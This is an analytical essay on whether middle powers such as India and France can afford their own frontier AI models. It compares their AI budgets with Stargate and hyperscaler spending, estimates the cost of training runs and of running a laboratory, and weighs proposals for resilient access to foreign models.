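# Can middle powers afford frontier AI? The compute-cost argument against owning national models

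## The argument and the budgets it compares

Sovereign AI is a country's ability to build, run or direct artificial intelligence on its own terms. Governments pursue it for national security, economic growth and better public services, and because they distrust foreign legal claims on their data. Authors differ on whether it requires a country to own AI models or only to control how it uses them. The disagreement matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the best capability of their time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these.

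A middle power is a country with substantial economic or technical strength that cannot match the United States or China in AI on its own. Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, counts sixteen countries as middle powers, including Canada, France, Japan, Indonesia and Vietnam, and adds the European Union.

The argument is mostly about compute, the processing power of AI chips. Developers need it to train a model, which means setting its billions of internal values (parameters) from data, and then to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. The usual chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU). The largest owners of GPUs are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta that run very large data centres. They report their spending on buildings and chips as capital expenditure (capex).

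### The argument in steps

The sceptics' case against national frontier models runs as follows.

1. A frontier model needs vast amounts of compute.
2. The AI budgets of middle powers are a tiny fraction of American spending.
3. A middle power therefore cannot build and own a frontier model.
4. It should instead secure dependable use of foreign models, with fallbacks in case supply stops.

The last step describes a policy of resilient access, and the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, argues for a version of it. The list covers both whether a country can pay for a frontier laboratory and whether it should. The first question depends on budgets and prices. The second depends on what else the country could buy with the money and how reliable foreign supply is, so a government that can afford a laboratory may still be wise not to build one.

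The conclusion that countries with small budgets can't afford a frontier model also depends on American spending being a fair measure of what one costs, a premise the list leaves out. If most of that spending goes to other things, a country with a far smaller budget might still be able to afford a frontier model.

Published sources usually make only part of this comparison. Chatham House cites Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre project, as an expression of US security strategy. It separately judges that fully homegrown AI for the United Kingdom is "not realistic in economic or practical terms", referring to the whole chain of AI capabilities, not only models. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) has the starkest ratio, about one to fifty, and treats it as a reason to care about private capital. The version examined here compares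 the budgets of Current AI and the IndiaAI Mission with those of Stargate and the hyperscalers. It has no single author, and its figures come from separate public sources.

Such figures need to be sorted by type before anyone compares them, because headlines can use "investment" for an endowment, a budget ceiling, an investment pledge or a quarter's actual purchases. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026), a study of AI investment in the European Union, concludes that scrutiny of this spending depends on carefully separating types of financial commitment.

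### Current AI and the IndiaAI Mission

Current AI is a non-profit foundation that the French government and its partners launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, reported an initial endowment of $400 million and a goal of raising $2.5 billion over five years. The MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* gives the same two sums. France contributed €100 million. Other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, and the software company Salesforce, and eight other countries supported the foundation at launch. By mid-2026, commitments stood only somewhere above the original $400 million.

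The foundation makes grants for what it calls public goods: datasets, open-source tools, small models for particular uses, and audits of AI systems. Martin Tisné, who led its creation, told Kahn that the bottleneck for such goods is data, not computing power. Spending has been slow. According to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, the first grants gave $3.2 million, less than 1% of the commitments, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. Asked whether that amount could make a difference, chief executive Ayah Bdeir answered that scale "is not always the measure". Current AI had also worked with the Indian government's language unit on Suno Sutra, a pocket device that runs AI offline in 22 Indian languages. Ten organisations built its open-source chatbot, Alpha Chat, in seven weeks from parts they already had. None of these groups was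 trying to train a frontier model.

The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, has an official outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years from March 2024, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). A crore is ten million, so this is about ₹104 billion, or roughly $1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time. The outlay is a ceiling for the whole period and covers seven lines of work, including datasets, training and start-up support. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) reports an analysis by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy school, which found that compute subsidies account for more than 40% of the outlay.

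Private companies bid to supply chips to a common pool, and the government subsidises the price for approved start-ups, universities and public bodies. By February 2026 the pool held more than 38,000 GPUs, priced at ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour. The government says this is nearly a third of the average world price.

A government reply to parliament in August 2026 lists the results. As ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) relates, the mission had selected 20 proposals for home-grown models, 12 of them large multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) and eight small language models. The applicants keep the intellectual property. Several models were already out:

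- Sarvam AI, a start-up, had released models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.
- Gnani.AI had released a speech-to-speech model.
- BharatGen, a consortium led by the technical university IIT Bombay, had released multilingual models.
- Avataar AI had released a video generator.

The government had also approved 237 projects for subsidised compute and sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for them. The whole pool, running continuously, would supply that in only about ten days, and users would pay about $7 million at the listed price. The GPU-hour total may not include the model builders' own allocations.

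The mission has produced working models for a sum that is small by the standards of American laboratories, but it is less clear whether it has produced independence. In June 2026 the state was preparing to take 1–2% of Sarvam in return for subsidised compute, as part of a $300 million funding round. The stake would be worth $15–30 million at the $1.5 billion valuation reported in Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. By November Sarvam had announced a service for running open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and several of these were Chinese. In *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan say it is legitimate to question a subsidised company building on foreign models, but they put more of the blame on a policy that picks champions without building an industry around them.

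Money is also not the only limit, because a larger budget does not immediately buy more compute when chips are short. Sahdev objects to the compute subsidy because chips get cheaper without public help, while someone has to collect data in Indian languages. Chip prices have fallen over the long run, as he argues, but in October 2026 Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) found Indian developers who had funding but were struggling to get chips, memory and power.

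### Stargate and the hyperscalers

Stargate is a private venture to build AI data centres in the United States. OpenAI announced it at the White House in January 2025 with the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle. *The Stargate Project* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, records a commitment of $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of which the partners intended to invest immediately. The first equity came from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, so one funder of the American side of the comparison is from a middle power.

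Evidence of construction is easier to find than a running total of the money spent. By April 2026 the first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, was operating, and the partners had named five more sites, with nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity. That summer, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) relayed an assessment that the project, after eighteen months, faced serious risks and had yet to prove it could become real infrastructure. OpenAI still kept adding to its plans, and in August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

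Two of the five later sites give an idea of the scale:

- **Shackelford County, Texas.** Construction was well under way in October 2026. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's ... Gas Power Plant*, reports a permit for 620 gas engines with 2,582 megawatts of capacity. India's cloud data centres had a combined capacity of about 1,280 megawatts at the start of the year.
- **Doña Ana County, New Mexico.** This site was still under construction in September 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that by the end of 2028 it will hold computing power equal to 5.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That is over 130 times the number of GPUs in India's pool.

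Most of the $500 billion has probably not been spent yet. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* put all active data-centre construction in Texas at $89.5 billion in August 2026, and three of the six Stargate sites are in that state. This is only a rough check, because construction figures may leave out the chips, which are a large part of the cost.

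The figures for the hyperscalers' capex are firmer, because listed companies report them every quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their full-year guidance totals $720–740 billion: $220 billion from Amazon, $195–205 billion from Google, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135–145 billion from Meta. This is a forecast, but the four had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September. They pay for this from their own revenue, which is an increasing strain. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after such investment, fell by 70% in a year.

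### What the ratios can and cannot show

At $210 billion a quarter, the four companies spend about $95 million an hour. The table shows how long several public budgets would last at that rate, and what share of Stargate's headline sum each represents. The last two rows use announcements that Chatham House records.

| Sum | Share of Stargate's $500 billion | Equivalent in the four companies' capex |
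|---|---|---|
| Current AI at launch, $400 million | 0.08% | 4 hours |
| IndiaAI Mission, about $1.25 billion | 0.25% | 13 hours |
| Current AI's five-year goal, $2.5 billion | 0.5% | 26 hours |
| South Korea's 2025 announcement, $75 billion | 15% | 33 days |
| United Arab Emirates' commitment, $200 billion | 40% | 88 days |

The arithmetic is sound and the gap is real, but the tiny fractions depend on choosing two small programmes. South Korea's figure is sixty times India's, although it is a promise, like Stargate's, and the amount delivered may be smaller. A large budget also does not necessarily pay for a national model. A good part of the United Arab Emirates' effort, for example, goes into hosting OpenAI's own data centres in Abu Dhabi.

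The programmes at the top of the table were also never meant to pay for a frontier laboratory. Current AI makes grants, and IndiaAI lowers the price of compute for many separate users. The ratio of their budgets to Stargate's is therefore weak evidence of what France or India could raise if either chose to fund a single developer.

Much of the American money buys computing capacity that cloud divisions rent to customers. Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter was $78.7 billion, of which its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that revenue at Microsoft's cloud business rose 48% and that Google's more than doubled, while Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Some of this capacity is abroad. Google is spending $15 billion, about twelve times the cost of the entire IndiaAI Mission,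 on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India.

The sceptics can fairly reply that having paying customers is itself an advantage. A company that rents out most of its chips can spread the cost of buildings, power contracts and engineers across that business and train its own models on the remaining chips. A national laboratory without customers would have to rely on taxpayers for the full cost. This is a serious point about whether a state could sustain a laboratory year after year, but it still does not show how much a model costs.

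The argument also compares public budgets with the cost of privately funded models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investors in the country put in $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. European governments committed about $3.7 billion in contracts over the same period, including $1.6 billion from the United Kingdom. By the sceptics' method, the US government could not afford a frontier model either. American frontier models exist because private investors paid for them, so a fair test of a middle power's means would count the private capital it could attract as well as its public budget.

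## What it costs to build a frontier model

Estimates of what a frontier model costs depend on how much of the developer's work they include. The narrowest cover only the final training run, the large computation that produces the released model. Fuller estimates add the earlier experiments and the salaries of the people who ran them. A company that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for all of this again every year, and the yearly bill keeps growing.

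### The final training run

Developers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A chip has a peak speed, but it spends much of its time waiting for data and reaches only a fraction of that peak. This fraction is its utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, convert operations into dollars with this formula:

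cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The part in brackets is the number of operations one chip completes in an hour. Dividing the total operations in the run by this number gives the GPU-hours needed.

Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak of 9.89×10^14 operations per second. At 35% utilisation, one chip completes about 1.25×10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 80 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $160 million. Around 37,000 chips could finish the run in three months. India's subsidised pool has slightly more chips than this, although several companies supply them and they probably could not work as one machine.

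Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15–35% and prices of $1.50–3.00 an hour. The cheapest combination gives about $120 million and the dearest about $560 million. Three further details affect the estimate:

- **Number format.** Chips work faster with less precise, 8-bit numbers. At the same utilisation, this would cut the cost by about a third.
- **Reinforcement learning.** In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The chips spend much of their time generating text, so utilisation drops. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. If half of the 10^26 operations were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the $160 million would become about $360 million.
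- **Chip rental prices.** Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the rise in GPU-hour prices at about 30% in the first months of 2026. Buyers with short contracts pay the most. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, told investors that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports. A government that wanted chips for a single run would be a short-term buyer.

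A middle power can find sums of this size. The $160 million in the example is about 13% of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year outlay and 40% of Current AI's launch funding.

A run of 10^26 operations is also a realistic size for a frontier model. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year used less than this, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outside estimates had been far higher. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains on several kinds of chip, so the formula gives a market price for such a run, not what Anthropic itself paid.

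Kaplan said "most," which allows for exceptions, and these may be the models that matter most here. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with a higher figure for Mythos and Fable, which are among Anthropic's most capable models, and probably for Opus 5.5. Nesov's possible figure for Fable 5.0 is 3×10^26 operations, an outsider's guess. Training at that scale would cost about $480 million at the rates in the example. Kaplan's statement also does not cover models that Anthropic has kept internal, or other companies' models.

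In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford estimated training costs for 45 models. They found that the cost of hardware and energy for a final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. They forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, too much for "all but the most well-funded organizations".

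That could still happen. Anthropic has postponed training its next large model to January 2027, and Nesov guesses that the run will take 1.5×10^27 operations, which would cost $2.4 billion at the example's rates. Cottier and colleagues mainly counted hardware depreciation, which is about half the rental price, but even by their measure the run would cost more than $1 billion unless newer chips made it much cheaper. The forecast has been less useful for estimating the minimum cost of advancing the frontier, since Anthropic advanced it in 2026 with runs that probably cost a few hundred million dollars or less.

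### Experiments, unreleased models and staff

Before a final training run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models and generates synthetic data, which is training material written by AI. It may also train large models that it never releases. Its R&D compute covers all of this work as well as the final runs. Companies rarely disclose how they divide it, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

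Denain and Wu estimated the operations behind each model the two companies had released and priced them with the formula above. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs. Because a company pays for compute months before a model comes out, they matched each year of spending with the models released one quarter later. They compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

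| Company and period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The shares are approximate, despite being given to decimal places. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Z.ai's spending figure includes compute bought from outside suppliers but not the company's own hardware. Final runs also probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently. But the estimates would have to be very wrong for the final run to be the main expense at any of the three companies, whose budgets differ by a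 factor of up to 35.

At these shares, a laboratory that spent $160 million a year on final runs would spend $0.7–1.7 billion on R&D compute in total. Cottier and colleagues found that R&D staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, counting the company shares staff received. Adding staff in that proportion brings the total to roughly $1–3 billion a year, or six to twenty times what the laboratory spends on final runs. The estimate combines ratios from different companies and years, so only its order of magnitude is reliable. The IndiaAI Mission's entire budget would cover this spending for five to fifteen months.

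Laboratories can also be much smaller than this. Epoch AI has separated R&D from inference for three companies. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its projections in late 2025 and are less certain than the others.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
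| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |

Over a full year, MiniMax's expenses would come to about $420 million and Z.ai's to about $620 million. The IndiaAI Mission averages $250 million a year, so a laboratory of this kind would cost more than India's present programme but far less than South Korea has announced. The laboratory would also need financial support for some time, because sales covered only 17% of MiniMax's expenses and 9% of Z.ai's.

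### Staying at the frontier

The leading companies now spend far more than these budgets. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is more than the $8.945 billion it spent in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Anthropic's spending has roughly quadrupled each year, and OpenAI's has roughly tripled. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, up from a reported $16 billion in 2025.

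At Anthropic's current rate of spending, close to $40 billion a year, the IndiaAI Mission's outlay would last eleven days. South Korea's $75 billion would last less than two years even if spending stopped growing.

These totals overstate the cost of developing models because they include inference for paying customers. R&D's current share of compute spending is uncertain. At Anthropic it was about 60% in 2025, and the same share would put R&D compute at about $6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But inference also cost Anthropic about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025. At that rate, its $17 billion of third-quarter revenue would have required $10.2 billion of inference, more than its entire compute bill. Inference has clearly become cheaper relative to revenue, and R&D's share could have risen or fallen. Even if R&D were only a quarter of the total, it would cost about $10 billion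 a year.

A national laboratory with few users would avoid most of the inference bill. Anthropic's customers, however, pay for far more than inference. They covered nearly all of its $17.5 billion in operating expenses in the quarter, including research. Investors and lenders pay for much of the expansion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* reports that in November 2025, when the company's annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion plan for American infrastructure. Epoch AI later identified nearly that much in debt financing. Nolan reports that by the end of September 2026 Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure.

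Data centres are the largest single item a country might consider buying. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. That is far more capacity than one model requires. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100s. At that ratio, a gigawatt could supply the 80 million GPU-hours in the worked example in less than four days. Companies need this much capacity because they run thousands of experiments and serve millions of users. A national laboratory could avoid the $38 billion purchase by renting compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for most of theirs. Renting at scale is still expensive, though. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s and part of a second one.

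### Whether cheaper training puts the frontier within reach

Kaplan's disclosure may encourage advocates of national models. If a run that advances the frontier costs a few hundred million dollars at most, and better methods keep cutting the price, a middle power might only need to wait. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale and uses it to estimate that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that costs $160 million to train today would cost about $27 million in a year and less than $5 million a year later.

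Developers have also found ways to improve a model without repeating the most expensive early training. In the figures that Faisal takes from Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training. But their scores on a general capability index rose from 127 to 142.5 to 149 because OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning. A national laboratory could therefore start from an open-weight model and spend its money on the later stages, if it accepted relying on a foreign model. It would still have to pay for the low utilisation that makes reinforcement learning expensive.

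Efficiency gains make a given level of capability cheaper to reach, but the frontier keeps advancing. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved each year by about as much as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The leading developers benefit from better methods too, and they add more compute every year. A country that waited for a 2026 model to become cheap would therefore still be behind the frontier when it built one.

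A laboratory that wants to keep pace on its own has to run experiments to discover better methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. The exponents are one researcher's assumption, but they show how the two inputs trade off. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on R&D compute in 2024 as MiniMax did in a similar period. Under this model, a laboratory with equally productive staff but one thirty-fifth of the compute would progress at about a fifth of the speed, and so would fall steadily behind.

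Small experiments can also be misleading. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small runs, or even make them worse, and become useful only in large runs. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. A laboratory that could afford only small tests might discard it.

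A follower does not have to discover everything itself, though, which is the best reply to the sceptics. Researchers publish their methods, and rumours spread about the rest. Engineers can study a leading model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it. Even knowing that something is possible saves money, because a laboratory then knows where to look. The most direct method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.

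If followers save on experiments, they should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than the leaders do. Denain and Wu tested this with their three companies. MiniMax's share was 22.6%, more than twice OpenAI's, which fits the prediction. Z.ai is also a follower, but its 12.3% share is close to OpenAI's and does not clearly fit. MiniMax's share also falls to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4–23.5%, when the Hailuo video models are excluded. Denain and Wu regard this as a lower bound because they could not remove the Hailuo experiments from the total. They conclude that, with only three companies and such wide margins, the evidence is too weak to settle the matter.

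The test could also miss savings. A follower that halved both its experiments and its final runs would spend half as much, but the ratio between them would not change. Absolute budgets are a better guide to such savings. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in a year, about 4% of OpenAI's 2024 total. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities in October 2026, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Z.ai may have spent much more by then, and cyber skills are only one measure. But its example suggests that a developer can stay within a year of the leaders for a small fraction of their spending, an amount many middle powers could raise.

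The cost of closing those last months depends on how long the leaders can keep expanding. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry could add compute, and fourfold growth would require global spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double each year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this impossible unless AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth. If the leaders' growth slows, followers would have a better chance of catching up on budgets that rise less steeply. Until then, a national laboratory aiming for the frontier itself would have to plan for costs that could multiply several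 times before it finished its first model.

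## Sovereignty as secure access instead of ownership

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka et al., January 2026) makes the fullest case for buying frontier AI abroad instead of building it. It defines sovereignty as "agency and choice", meaning a state's ability to make deliberate decisions about how it uses and governs AI. On this definition, a government can buy all its frontier models from foreign companies and remain sovereign, provided it has alternatives and can change course. In the foreword, Tony Blair calls failing to use the best systems one of the greatest threats to sovereignty.

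### Why the Institute rejects self-sufficiency

Song and colleagues' main evidence is that a few countries hold nearly all the compute. Using Epoch AI's data, they estimate that the United States hosts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and all other countries roughly 10%, most of it in Europe. Only 32 countries have data centres built for AI.

The shares count machines by location, not ownership. An American company's data centre in India counts towards the 10%, so middle powers probably control less than that.

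The figures are less informative about what a middle power could build, because a frontier training run would need only a small fraction of that 10%.

Song and colleagues also write that a state-of-the-art model requires "billions of dollars in compute, data and engineering talent". That figure is closer to the cost of running a laboratory than to the cost of most final training runs. Their example is Colossus 2, a data centre whose chips alone probably cost more than $6 billion, but its owner, xAI, can use it for many models.

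The paper describes a trilemma between control, capability and coherence. A country gains control by investing at home and capability by using the best foreign systems. Coherence means that its regulatory, industrial, fiscal and diplomatic policies support one another. Song and colleagues argue that no state can maximise all three.

Control and capability do conflict, since money spent on domestic hardware usually buys less performance than the same money spent on a foreign service. Coherence fits the trilemma less well. A government that restricts foreign cloud companies while asking them for priority access is incoherent because it has not chosen between control and capability, and it seems to gain little by staying incoherent. The trilemma is therefore mostly a trade-off between control and capability.

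### Control, steer or depend

Song and colleagues divide AI into seven layers: compute, energy, data, models, applications, skills and governance. For each one, a government chooses among three postures:

- Control means ownership, legal authority or exclusive command. It does not require nationalisation, and often means only that a foreign provider cannot withdraw a critical system on its own.
- Steer means influencing a system without owning it, through regulation, public purchasing, standards and partnerships. It works only if the government has enough market power and credibility.
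- Depend means relying on foreign suppliers.

Dependence can be negotiated or passive. A country in "maker" dependence develops systems jointly with its supplier or secures a transfer of technology, as Brazil hopes to do through joint AI laboratories with China. A country in "taker" dependence adopts a finished system that it can barely modify, audit or govern, and a long contract may make it hard to leave.

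Japan uses all three postures. It seeks control over some compute through its Fugaku supercomputer and the planned successor, FugakuNEXT. Japanese developers have also built open-weight models suited to Japanese, including Fugaku-LLM. Japan steers by leading the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries develop shared principles for advanced AI. It depends on imported energy and allied supply chains, and still uses foreign frontier models. If a foreign company stopped serving those models, Japan could keep some services running on its own machines.

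This protection is limited because the domestic machines need foreign parts. Nvidia is a partner in FugakuNEXT, and Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that this exposes Noetra to US jurisdiction. Installed chips would keep working if exports stopped, but Japan would struggle to replace or add to them. Its fallback therefore protects it better against losing a model than against a long interruption in chip supplies. The fallback's value also depends on how many public services it could support, for which Song and colleagues' account of Japan gives no figure.

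The framework helps a government find such dependencies but is less useful for deciding how many to accept. It does not rank the three postures, so almost any combination can count as a strategy.

### What resilient access requires

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three ways access can fail. A supplier may raise its prices, ration its service when computing power is short, or cut a country off completely. Being able to change vendors protects against high prices. Buying from data centres in several countries reduces the risk of rationing. A complete cut-off is the hardest to prepare for, because the country then needs models and machines that the supplier cannot disable.

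Song and colleagues recommend measures against all three, in varying detail.

| Component | What they specify | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Joint bargaining by neighbouring or allied states; systems that work across several clouds | How many suppliers, and whether they should answer to different governments |
| Contracts | Multi-year access with minimum compute, stable prices, non-interruption clauses, emergency access and audit rights | How a contract survives an order from the supplier's government |
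| Ability to switch | Open interfaces, common data formats, portable data and models, legal rights to switch | How fast a service must switch, and how often to rehearse it |
| Open-weight fallback | Models adapted to national needs, used alongside frontier systems | How capable the fallback must be |
| Domestic compute | Enough to run models for health care, justice, border management and national security | How much that is, and what it costs |

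The contract terms are the most detailed part of the proposal, but they protect least against a complete cut-off. A non-interruption clause binds the company but not its government. No supplier could have honoured such a clause when the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) therefore calls for governments to negotiate with each other for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Song and colleagues do anticipate disputes over export controls, and rely on domestic compute to keep critical services running during them.

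Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, also fill several gaps in the table. They recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, which in practice means one American and one Chinese. An open-weight model would be a further fallback. The country should store its own copy, because a government can close a download site as easily as an online service. Operators of security-critical systems should regularly practise switching to the open-weight model.

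The estimated cost of domestic capacity for running models ranges from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to national needs would cost less than $10 million, and testing and skilled staff would cost tens of millions a year. These figures are rough orders of magnitude, but well below the $1–3 billion a year estimated earlier for a frontier laboratory. They exclude fees for foreign models, which the country would pay for as long as it relied on them.

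The cost of a fallback depends mostly on how many people must use it at once. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, recommends groups of at least 64 AI chips for running its large open-weight model Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 per chip. At that price, 64 chips would cost $2–3 million, and $100 million would pay for roughly 30 to 50 such groups. A government can't tell whether that is enough until it has estimated the needs of its critical services. It could start with the forecasts that Song and colleagues recommend, which cover national compute demand one, three and five years ahead.

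### How much access is worth paying for

Sceptics of national frontier models disagree about how much the frontier itself matters. Song and colleagues expect most of the value to come from applications, many of which can run on smaller models. Leicht thinks that a country using slightly weaker AI could fall behind in three ways:

- Its companies could lose business to better-equipped rivals.
- Its civil service could struggle with a flood of AI-written filings and legal challenges.
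- Attackers could use stronger models than its defenders have.

The point about attackers is the most persuasive, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness. The claim about companies is more speculative. Leicht's examples are high-frequency trading and AI development, where tiny advantages can decide who wins, but most industries are not like that. He acknowledges that the outcome is uncertain.

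He is more confident that middle powers cannot build frontier AI themselves, because the American data centres they would have to match keep growing. He sees little hope in a new method that needs less compute, because large laboratories can also search for new methods faster.

Leicht also doubts that fast followers, which trail the leaders at much lower cost, can last. If their costs rise with the frontier while the leaders collect most of the revenue, their losses will grow. The heavy losses at MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025 are consistent with this, although young companies often lose money.

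Leicht's other worry is political. A government that has invested in a national champion may keep waiting for it to succeed, and may push public bodies to use its inferior products in the meantime. Yet his own protection against being cut off includes a fast follower in a dependable allied country. He suggests that European countries could treat the French developer Mistral as a shared fallback. Under this version of resilient access, most countries would not need their own model developer, but some ally would need one, and someone would have to cover its losses. In *The Moonshot*, a later essay, Leicht still calls access deals the best option but accepts that they will not work in every scenario.

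Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*, asks where sovereignty is worth its price. She compares it to insurance against an unlikely but damaging event, and points out that buyers usually have more alternatives than they think. They can switch to a similar product, make the same thing another way, return to older technology or, at great expense, rebuild an industry at home. Her reasoning can be written as a simple test. Extra sovereignty is worth buying if:

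p × L + B > C

Here p is the yearly probability of losing the foreign supply, and L is the loss that the extra capability would prevent. B is the capability's yearly benefit even if the foreign supply continues, such as skills and bargaining power, and C is its yearly cost.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fallback costs $100 million a year and would prevent a $5 billion loss if access were cut off. Ignoring other benefits, it pays for itself if the chance of a cut-off is above 2% a year. A laboratory that costs $2 billion a year and prevents the same loss would need a chance above 40%. A cheap fallback is therefore easier to justify. An advocate of a national laboratory has to establish that it would prevent much larger losses than the fallback, or bring large benefits in normal times.

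AI may be riskier to import than some of the goods Allas discusses. One of her examples is Britain's F-35 fighter jets, which depend on American software updates and spare parts. If the United States withheld these, the jets would become less capable over time, whereas access to a model running in a foreign data centre can end at once. Users of such a model therefore need a substitute ready beforehand.

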